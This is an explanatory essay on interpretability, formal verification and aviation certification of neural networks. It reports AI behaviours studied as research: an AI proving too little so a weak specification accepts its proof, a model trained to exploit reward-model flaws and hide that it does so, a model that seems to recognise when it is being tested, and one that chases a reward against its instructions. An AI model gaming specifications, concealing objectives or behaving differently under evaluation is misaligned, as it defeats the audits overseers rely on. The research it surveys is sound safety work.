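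A test that triggers a defect proves that the defect exists, but even when a search finds nothing, proving that there are no defects requires an argument that covers every run.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Lean and Isabelle, the program that checked the seL4 proof, accept a proof only if each step follows from a fixed set of logical rules. A small part of each program, called the kernel, enforces those rules. The kernel of HOL Light, a relative of Isabelle, is a few hundred lines long, so one person could read it in an afternoon.

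People who trust the proof checker's kernel don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. An AI system can produce thousands of pages of proof that no person will ever read, and a mistake in any of them will make the checker reject the proof. This makes AI systems well suited to finding and proving invariants, which took the most effort in the work on seL4. If an AI system guesses a wrong invariant, it wastes computing time but cannot lead to a false theorem.

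AI systems can already produce difficult proofs about procedures. The computer-checked refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, prove that a particular procedure solves every 3-SAT formula within a certain number of steps. A working operating system has far more parts and a much longer specification, so these proofs don't show how much AI would reduce the 46,000 person-years that a proof of the Linux kernel might take at seL4's rate.

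Somebody also has to read the specification. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list, and the specification requires the result to be in increasing order. This function meets it:

```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the result be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so a checker would accept a proof that it is correct. The specification should also have required the result to contain the same items as the input. Such gaps are a greater danger when one AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof, because proving too little is an easy way to get a proof accepted. People must therefore still read the specification, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

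### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to have one model read another. They used GPT-4 to write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* explains the procedure, which has three steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 looks at passages of text, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
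2. GPT-4 then gets the explanation without the activations and simulates the neuron, by predicting how active it will be at each token of a passage.
3. A program scores the explanation by how closely the predictions match the real activations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one of the explanations, which was that a neuron fires for "movies, characters, and entertainment". The score is based on the correlation between the two lists of activations, so a perfect match scores 1 and a useless explanation scores about 0.

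A made-up neuron that responds to cats and to American states shows what the score can miss. Suppose the explanation mentions only cats.

| | The | cat | slept | in | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Simulated from "cats" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.75, although the explanation leaves out half of what the neuron does. On a passage without any states, the same explanation would get a perfect score.

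Most explanations scored poorly even by this fairly lenient measure. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The 1.7 per cent that Cammarata now quotes as the project's most generous figure is about 5,200 neurons.

Explanations scored higher when larger models wrote them, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. Human explanations were still better than GPT-4's. But scores were lower when the network being explained was larger, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. If both the networks and the models explaining them grow, it is not obvious which effect will be stronger.

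Researchers have since extended the approach to attention heads, the features of sparse autoencoders and whole circuits, as *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) recounts. The results depend heavily on the network. In a test where guessing would be right half the time, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that neuron labels were right 57 to 67 per cent of the time in ordinary networks and 87 per cent of the time in a network that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. The 95 per cent that Tigges and colleagues reported came from an easier test. Even a good AI reader can't label neurons well if no simple label fits them.

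The 2023 explanations also described only what activates a neuron, not what effect it has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely or help count sentences, but the label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

In the 2023 project, people designed the procedure and GPT-4 filled in the answers. Interpretability agents are AI systems that work more like a human researcher. A researcher who suspected that a neuron responds to cats would test it on lions, cartoon cats and the word "catalogue", then revise the hypothesis.

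One of the first AI systems for inspecting neural networks was MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024 for image networks. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes MAIA as using a set of interpretability tools to create new images, select informative examples and work out what a part of the network responds to or when it fails. *NeuronScope* uses several agents to explain neurons in language models, especially those with more than one meaning. One agent can propose a meaning while another looks for reasons to reject it.

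The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) starts a step earlier, by finding the features. One agent extracts features from a language model and picks out those that mark a given category of text. A second agent explains these features, and a coordinator runs a loop of tests and revisions. The coordinator has less freedom than the word "agent" suggests, because its instructions forbid it to invent new tasks.

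Agents remove some of the human labour that limits circuit tracing, but somebody has to judge their conclusions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies an agent that designs experiments on each part of a circuit and explains that part's role. Its explanations seemed to agree well with those of human experts, but a closer look showed that this agreement hid problems with the evaluation.

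Scoring an agent by how well it agrees with the human explanation could mislead. The agent may have seen the published explanation of a famous circuit during training, and could then give the expected answer whatever its experiments showed. The human explanation may also be incomplete, as it was for GPT-2 small, and an agent that found something new would then lose marks for disagreeing.

### Models that put activations into words

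Another approach is to train a model to describe activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a system with two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation pattern from a layer of that model and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation pattern from the description alone.

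Nobody knows the correct description of an activation pattern, so the researchers can't train the verbalizer on right answers. They instead reward it when the reconstructor gets close to the original numbers. The measure is:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Initial training of both parts on summaries of text written by another model brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The remaining error means the descriptions leave out a good deal of what the activations contain.

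The researchers used the system on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the system's descriptions long before the model wrote any, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that in some training examples somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

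That is about as good as evidence for an explanation gets, because the faulty examples exist whether or not anyone believes the descriptions. Reading a description also takes much less skill than reading an attribution graph. But a description covers what one activation pattern contains at one layer and doesn't explain how the model computed that pattern.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can hide something in a model so that they have a known answer to check an inspection against. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

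The objective concerned reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training. The target model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor therefore had to find one cause behind dozens of odd behaviors.

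Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of this task to an AI auditor in 2026, using a model trained in the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the success rates for auditors that couldn't see the training data:

| Auditor | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|
| AI agent with descriptions of activations | 12–15% of attempts |
| AI agent without them, even with other interpretability tools | Under 3% |

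These rates aren't comparable with the success of the human teams, because those teams had the training data, and that access matters a great deal. AI auditors that could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the invented study, usually found the study almost immediately. Auditors with all the data did worse because they treated the later stages of training as the likelier source and mostly searched there.

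Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for the idea that connects the habits. The descriptions expressed that idea, and some named the Oxford study, although the text used to train the describing system never mentioned it.

The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because earlier work had already found a feature for flaws in reward models at the layer where the researchers applied their system. When they trained the system on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

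A success rate of 13 per cent sounds low, but AI auditors can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − 0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.94

The auditor would then have 20 reports, most of them wrong. In the experiment, another model graded each report against the known answer. A real audit has no known answer, so the auditor would need another way to pick out the correct report.

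### How people can check an explanation

An AI system's bug reports are easy to check. If it submitted 20 reports and 19 were false, running the tests would show which one was correct. Researchers also have several ways to check explanations of neural networks, but a wrong explanation can pass any one of them.

| Check | A wrong explanation can pass because |
|---|---|
| Predict activations from it | The test passages may leave out the cases where it fails |
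| Rebuild the activations from it | The reconstructor can tolerate false statements |
| Change the network's internals and watch the output | The change may have side effects that produce the expected output |
| Compare it with a human explanation | The human explanation may be wrong, or the AI system may have seen it before |
| Try the method on a planted answer | Real objectives may be harder to find than planted ones |

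Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the second check closely. The descriptions contained many false statements about the text the model had just read, and the proportion did not fall noticeably as the reconstruction improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. The researchers then deleted single statements and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true statement usually did more harm than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for them to tell whether any particular statement was true.

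They recommend trusting general themes more than details, and statements that recur at neighbouring tokens more than those that appear once. This is sensible advice, but they could confirm it only for statements about the text, such as whether a passage mentions a source, which anyone can check by rereading. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model "suspects" something.

The two parts of the system might also have developed a private code, in which the words carry information that a human reader wouldn't notice. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

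Interventions are more convincing because they test causes. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and a description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The intervention worked only about half the time, making the model end the line with "mouse" or "house", and some of the lines were odd. Pushing a model towards mice could also make it write "mouse" even if it hadn't planned a rhyme.

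A second experiment avoids that weakness. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the descriptions had probably captured something the model used to choose. But small changes to the prompt altered the model's original behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result through the public version of the model.

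Some questions allow only indirect checks. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The figure generally fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic, as it should if it measures recognition. On a test involving blackmail, however, the descriptions showed recognition less often than the model's written reasoning did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response and probably missed the relevant ones.

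A mathematical proof like those of Gross and colleagues would avoid these weaknesses, but nobody can yet turn an explanation of a large language model into a proof that the model has a property as broad as honesty.

### Explanations too long for anyone to follow

Even if an AI system produced a complete and correct explanation of a large network, it might be too long to be of use to a person. The descriptions of activations run to about 500 tokens for each token the model reads or writes, so describing a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 500,000 tokens, or roughly 375,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 25 hours to read them, and they would cover only one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical even to generate descriptions for every token in transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

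Some of the explanation of a network might be impossible to state briefly. OpenAI's 2023 project raised the possibility that neurons represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. An AI reader could perhaps use such a concept to predict the network's behavior accurately but be unable to explain the concept to the person who asked.

A long argument can still be trustworthy. People can rely on the seL4 proof because the theorem is much shorter than the proof and a small program checks the steps. A long explanation of a network usually has neither advantage. Its conclusion might be that the model will not deceive its users, but nobody has defined exactly what that means, and no program can confirm that the conclusion follows from millions of statements in ordinary language.

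People could check a sample of the statements instead. If 1 per cent of them are wrong, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If only one in a million is wrong, the same check has a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. A sample can therefore show whether an explanation is mostly reliable, but it does very little to rule out a single dangerous exception.

The remaining option is to have an AI system read the explanation and report what matters. The person who has to decide whether to use the network would still be unable to inspect it, even though the AI system could. That person could ask a second AI system to look for mistakes in the report, and could easily confirm any mistake that comes with a reproducible example. Finding no mistakes is good evidence for the report only if the second system would probably have noticed one. Two copies of one model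 are likely to overlook the same mistakes, and the verbalizer that describes a model's activations starts out as a copy of that model.

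## How safety certification treats code and neural networks

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, a government agency has to accept evidence that the aircraft's software is safe. Certifiers therefore have to decide whether they can inspect a neural network the way they inspect code. In aviation, they have decided that their methods for code are not enough, and they are writing separate rules for networks.

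Developers of conventional aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011. Both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. The three work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which want to use neural networks in aircraft.

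### Requirements, code and tests

DO-178C requires more evidence when a failure would do more harm. Part of that evidence is structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every condition in every decision, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
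| B | Hazardous | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No structural coverage required |

The developer also has to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and the code back to a requirement. Tracing forwards reveals anything the programmers forgot, and tracing backwards reveals code that nobody asked for. Suppose an aircraft's ground spoilers, the wing panels that rise after landing to reduce lift, may extend only if the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground. The code might be:

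```
if armed and (wheels_turning or weight_on_wheels):
    extend_spoilers()
```

The decision has three conditions and eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for level A:

| Test | Armed | Wheels turning | Weight on wheels | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 runs both lines, which satisfies level C. Adding test 3 gives the decision both outcomes, which satisfies level B. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, so the tests must also show that changing each condition alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 2 do this for `armed`, tests 1 and 3 for `wheels_turning`, and tests 3 and 4 for `weight_on_wheels`. If a mistake elsewhere left `armed` always true, tests 1 and 3 would still pass, but test 2 would fail.

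A decision with n conditions typically takes n + 1 tests instead of the 2ⁿ needed to try every combination, so twenty conditions take 21 tests instead of about a million. Because each decision has its own tests, testers don't have to try every path through the program.

Even this level of coverage can miss a fault. In Python, `and` takes precedence over `or`, so if the programmer left out the brackets, the spoilers would extend whenever there was weight on the wheels, even if they were not armed. All four tests would still pass, and they would fully cover the faulty decision too.

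DO-178C requires developers to derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code. Someone testing the requirement "never extend unless armed" should think to try an unarmed aircraft with weight on its wheels. Developers then measure coverage to find any code the tests didn't run. If they find some, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

### Full coverage from a single input

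The program that runs a neural network is short, and almost any input executes nearly all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that one test case can give 100 per cent coverage. Even if a programmer writes ReLU as an "if" statement, the same line handles every neuron, so an input that activates some neurons and not others takes both branches. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would ruin the network, but coverage would probably still be 100 per cent.

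Tracing fails for a similar reason. An engineer can trace the line of code that multiplies weights by activations to a requirement for that multiplication, but what a network does depends on its weights, and nobody chose any of them to meet a particular requirement.

DO-178C requires developers to verify that the values are correct in files of numbers that a program reads. For example, an engineer can check an aircraft's maximum weight against the aircraft's documents. A weight in a neural network has no correct value of its own, because different sets of weights can give the same outputs, as in the exclusive-or network.

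SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the joint committee writing a standard for machine learning, describes the same gap. People design conventional software for other people to read and audit, and its source code can be traced to what the system is supposed to do. In machine learning, a machine produces the detailed design, which people can't directly understand or trace in this way.

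### Counting neurons instead of lines

If covering the code is too easy, testers could try to cover the neurons. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage for this purpose:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the network version of statement coverage. Pei and colleagues compared the two measures on three networks for each kind of data, using ten random inputs per network.

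| Data | Code coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 26–33% |
| Photographs | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Views from a car | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
| PDF files, some malicious | 100% | 17–20% |
| Android apps, some malicious | 100% | 10–29% |

Neuron coverage, at least, can still be improved after ten tests. DeepXplore, the researchers' testing tool, is designed to raise it. It takes several networks trained for the same job and alters an input to try to make them disagree and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so the tool can find likely errors without anyone supplying the right answer. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left, but it turned right into a guardrail after the tool slightly darkened the picture.

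DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, but trying to raise neuron coverage may have contributed little to that result. In three trials with handwritten digits, the tool found fewer disagreements between networks when it also tried to raise coverage. In the first trial, the number fell from 871 to 776, while coverage rose only from 69.4 to 70.6 per cent. The altered images did become more varied, which Pei and colleagues consider more useful than a higher count because many disagreements can have the same cause.

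The exclusive-or network shows how a fault can survive full neuron coverage. Suppose the weight from x₁ to h₁ is 0 instead of 1.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Active neurons | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | h₁, y | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | h₁, h₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | None | 0 | 1 |

The first two tests activate all three neurons and give the right answers, so a tester who stopped at 100 per cent neuron coverage would never try the input that fails.

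### Does higher coverage find more errors?

Researchers soon disagreed about how hard it was to reach full neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can activate nearly every neuron, and that errors remain to be found at 100 per cent coverage. The choice of threshold probably explains part of the difference from DeepXplore's figures. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the same set of activations produces 67 per cent coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent with a threshold of 0.75.

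The same paper reports a large test of whether raising coverage improves the tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with two standard attack methods, which make small changes to an image so that a network gets it wrong. They modified these methods to activate more neurons as well, and produced 2,095 sets of tests, with more than 200,000 images, for eight networks. They then measured how coverage correlated with three qualities of the tests. For each quality there were 64 results:

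| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Success in making the network err | 2 | 33 |
| Realism of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of the network's answers | 3 | 21 |

Raising coverage therefore did more harm than good in these experiments. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal, though they don't call it useless. The errors they studied all came from deliberate attacks, so the results might differ for errors a network makes in ordinary use.

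Deliberate attacks may also explain the earlier successes of coverage-guided testing. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that inputs that fool a network are spread throughout the space that coverage measures divide up. A tool that searches for such inputs will therefore find them whether or not it also tries to raise coverage.

Later measures used more information than whether a neuron passed a threshold. Neural Coverage, a leading measure from 2023, tracks how widely activations vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, use a single neuron to show why this is a poor way to track progress. If two tests give activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score can fall as testing continues.

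The inventors of Neural Coverage avoid this fall by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score. But the score then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found that reordering them could lower it by up to 10.42 per cent. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so a certifier couldn't use it to decide when a developer had tested enough.

These failures don't prove that networks differ in kind from programs. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that code coverage may not correlate with finding defects either. But code coverage has another use in certification, because an engineer who finds a line the tests never ran can ask which requirement it serves. A neuron the tests never activated might respond to something rare and important or do nothing useful, and there is no requirement to check it against.

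### Evidence about data and performance

SAE International's 2021 report *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviewed the existing standards and explained why engineers couldn't rely on them for AI. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, similarly finds that the regulator's existing specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover neural networks. It also mentions the common criticism that networks look like black boxes, "unlike rule-based software".

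EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which requires the developer to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs it has not seen before. In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that it takes this approach because nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process that produced it. Some of the new evidence has a rough counterpart in DO-178C.

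| Conventional code | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Trace requirements to code and back | Trace each version of the model to its data and training run |
| Review the code for errors | Check the data for gaps, bias and wrong labels |
| Measure how much code the tests exercise | Check that separate test data represent the conditions of use |
| Test unusual and invalid inputs | Test noisy and unfamiliar inputs, and estimate how well results will carry over to new ones |

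One of the examples in EASA's 2024 guidance is a system that uses a camera to guide landings. If the system has to recognise runways at dusk in the rain, the developer needs enough pictures of runways in those conditions to both train and test the network. An inspector can check that the pictures exist and have the right labels. This is useful evidence about the training material, but it doesn't show what the network learned.

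EASA also wants technical explanations for developers and certifiers and simpler ones for pilots. But its 2024 guidance lists the limits of human comprehension among the challenges. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that where people can't fully understand a model's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

DO-178C still applies to the software that runs the network. The developer must also show that the model works as well on the aircraft's computer as it did after training, since that computer may use different software and hardware from the one used for training.

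### Where the rules stood in late 2026

Neither the European rules nor the joint standard was final. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

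In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to more automated systems and to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Concept papers describe what EASA expects of developers but are not binding.

The joint standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. An early draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page about the committee, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in June 2027.

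The FAA has started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, to replace an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only level D. Collins described the network's design, data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could meet its existing rules.

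The agreement is progress, but it avoided the hardest part of the problem, because DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage for conventional code at level D either. The FAA also worries that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers build a network. It wants direct evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and how much small input changes affect its output.

### Why networks are kept out of the most critical functions

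The first version of the joint standard covers only levels C and D, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. EASA also intends to refuse machine learning at levels A and B at first. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of experience and of accepted assurance methods.

Good test results can't easily fill the gap, as a rough calculation shows. Under the rules for airliners, a system should fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying non-stop about 340 years. For a major failure, the limit is about one in 100,000 hours, and the same aircraft could fly the necessary 300,000 hours in less than two weeks.

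These limits apply to aircraft systems, and regulators don't assign a failure rate to software alone. But the arithmetic is the same for code and networks, so testing alone can't justify conventional software at level A either. Certifiers accept such software partly because people can review its design and trace every part to a requirement. They don't yet have an accepted substitute for these checks when the software is a neural network.

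### Small networks and large programs

Which of these rules apply depends on whether people wrote the detailed design to meet requirements or training produced it from data, not on the system's size. A conventional program with hundreds of thousands of lines can follow DO-178C, but Collins's network needed a special agreement even though it was compact, so certifiers are not treating networks simply as very large programs.

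This is good evidence of a practical difference, but weaker evidence that networks are opaque in a way that programs are not. The new rules would apply to an aircraft network trained to compute exclusive-or with only nine parameters, even though it would be easy to check by hand. An old program with no written requirements would fail DO-178C, however easy it was to read. Certification depends on how developers worked and what they recorded, as well as on what a reader can understand.

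Aviation also has separate guidance for differences that few people would call fundamental. DO-178C has supplements for object-oriented programming and model-based development, and another standard, DO-254, covers electronic hardware. Regulators write new guidance when the usual evidence doesn't fit, and there may be no deeper reason.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule than EASA's. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers a system unsuitable if people can't understand or track how it makes decisions. The association also says that calling a system AI doesn't justify less understanding or control. EASA agrees that AI must not lower safety expectations, but it is willing to accept other evidence where understanding is incomplete.

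EASA plans to reconsider its limits as methods improve. Formal verification could eventually prove that a network never gives a particular unsafe output within its operating range. A certifier could then rely on that proof without knowing what any of the weights is for.

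## The argument that size alone makes networks opaque

Aviation regulators apply separate rules to networks because of how developers produce them, but the way a network is produced doesn't explain why the finished network is hard to understand. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Anders Søgaard argues that size explains it. He thinks a huge model of any other kind would be just as hard to understand, and that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them.

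Before Søgaard, Ratti and López Rubio (2018) argued in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning* that the more components a model has, the less biologists can understand it and the less it explains. Søgaard goes further by trying to rule out the other possible causes of opacity.

### What an expert might be unable to explain

Søgaard calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it *training-opaque* if they can't say how, in general, the training data produced its parameters. A doctor could likewise explain a cancer diagnosis either by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

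Both definitions concern what Creel calls functional transparency. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists them beside a similar distinction by Boge, who separates how a network learns from what it learns. Unlike Søgaard, Boge thinks opacity about what a network learns is unique to deep networks.

### Adding one property at a time

To find what makes networks opaque, Søgaard starts with a model that everyone agrees is transparent, adds one property, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He points out that the opposite test, removing a property from a network to see whether it becomes clear, fails if opacity has several causes. Similarly, shortening a book's long sentences won't make it easy if its subject is also difficult.

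He uses two simple kinds of model. A decision tree is a set of nested if-else questions that a computer builds from data. One of his examples gives 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders:

```
if red:
    if cylinder: return 1
    return 0
if cylinder: return 0
return 1
```

This is the exclusive-or function from earlier with the answers reversed.

The other kind of model is Naive Bayes, which treats each clue as independent evidence. Suppose "superb" is four times as common in positive film reviews as in negative ones, and "dull" is three times as common in negative ones. If a review contains both words and the odds start out even, the model multiplies the odds by four and divides by three, which gives odds of 4 to 3 that the review is positive. Anyone can check the numbers by counting words in the training data.

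Søgaard tests five properties that people have blamed for the opacity of networks.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculates with continuous values, not just yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Does more than add up weighted inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Has internal parts with no defined meaning | No | No |
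| Incrementality | Learns from small batches of data in sequence | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

Søgaard argues that a Naive Bayes model with a million parameters becomes hard to follow as the reviews get longer, even though a person can consider each word separately. If a 50-word review has four positive words and two negative ones, a reader can see that the four outweigh the two. At the same rate, a 5,000-word review has 400 positive words and 200 negative ones, too many to keep in mind. He thinks most people couldn't follow a decision tree with millions of nested questions either. But each number in the Naive Bayes model still comes from a simple count, so size does not make it training-opaque.

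Continuous values alone do not make a model opaque, because Naive Bayes calculates with probabilities and is easy to follow when small. A small decision tree can also branch on a continuous value such as height, with one branch for people above a certain height and another for everyone else.

For nonlinearity, Søgaard compares ReLU to a simple tax system, in which the rule changes at a threshold. He then combines two such rules:

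```
if x > 30: f = 3*x + 4
else: f = x
if f > 15: g = 4*f + 3
else: g = x
```

The result is x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for values above 30. A longer sequence would be harder to follow, but he attributes that to its length.

He similarly argues that a unit with no defined meaning in a small network is no more mysterious than a combination of physical quantities. Physicists multiply mass by velocity to get momentum, and mass is itself the product of volume and density. The exclusive-or network supports his argument, because a reader can work out that h₁ counts the ones even though nobody labelled it.

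If Søgaard is right, rounding a network's weights or making the network linear won't be enough to make it understandable. People would need a much smaller model that behaves similarly, and, as with circuits, a shorter account tends to be less faithful. Even if researchers could remove 19 of every 20 parameters from a million-parameter network, 50,000 would remain.

### Whether training history matters

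Søgaard argues that training can't affect a network's inference-opacity. Training starts from random weights, and there is a tiny but non-zero chance that these are exactly the weights another network reached after long training. The two networks would then be identical, and so equally hard to understand, even though one had learned nothing.

This argument counts against the claim in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that nobody can know which algorithm a network carries out precisely because the algorithm developed autonomously during training. A copy of the network that arose by chance would be just as unreadable. Training could still explain why the weights people actually have to read are hard to understand.

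Training history does matter for training-opacity. Suppose a program starts with a weight of 0 and moves it halfway towards each number it reads. Reading 4 and then 8 moves the weight to 2 and then 5, while reading 8 and then 4 moves it to 4 and leaves it there. An average would be 6 in either order. So even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque if nobody recorded the order of the data. Some incremental methods avoid this problem. For example, ID5R builds the same decision tree from the same data in any order.

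A complete record of training would let somebody repeat it, but they might still not understand it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that even designers with full access to the training process are surprised by what happens in it. They attribute this to feedback and to the process's sensitivity to the starting weights and the data, and they suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. Their question is broader than Søgaard's, because it covers how the weights change throughout training as well as how the data led to the final values. Conventional programs don't have quite this problem, since people can usually ask the programmer or look up why a line was added.

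### Why the test is likely to single out size

Søgaard's test has a serious weakness because it starts with small models, and a person can check a small enough model by hand regardless of its other properties. Size is therefore almost the only property that the test could show to be sufficient for inference-opacity. A fairer comparison would use two equally large models that differ in some other way.

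Some properties may also make a model opaque only when combined. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) attributes the opacity of trained networks largely to the combination of their very large number of dimensions, their nonlinearity, and the partly random process that sets their weights.

Size and nonlinearity interact, because nonlinearity is harmless in a small model but makes a large one much harder to read. A network with 20 layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, has 20 million weights. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, multiplying by one layer's weights and then by the next layer's is the same as multiplying once by a third set. All 20 layers therefore reduce to a single layer with one million weights. Each output is then a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and a reader can rank the inputs by how much they contribute. With ReLU, the layers don't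 reduce in this way, and the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

Søgaard anticipates the objection about combinations and gives two replies. One is that not all deep networks have all five properties. Some have no nonlinear functions, and some use only two values for their parameters. All the relevant networks are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are some models usually considered transparent. Online random forests, for example, combine many decision trees and update them as data arrive.

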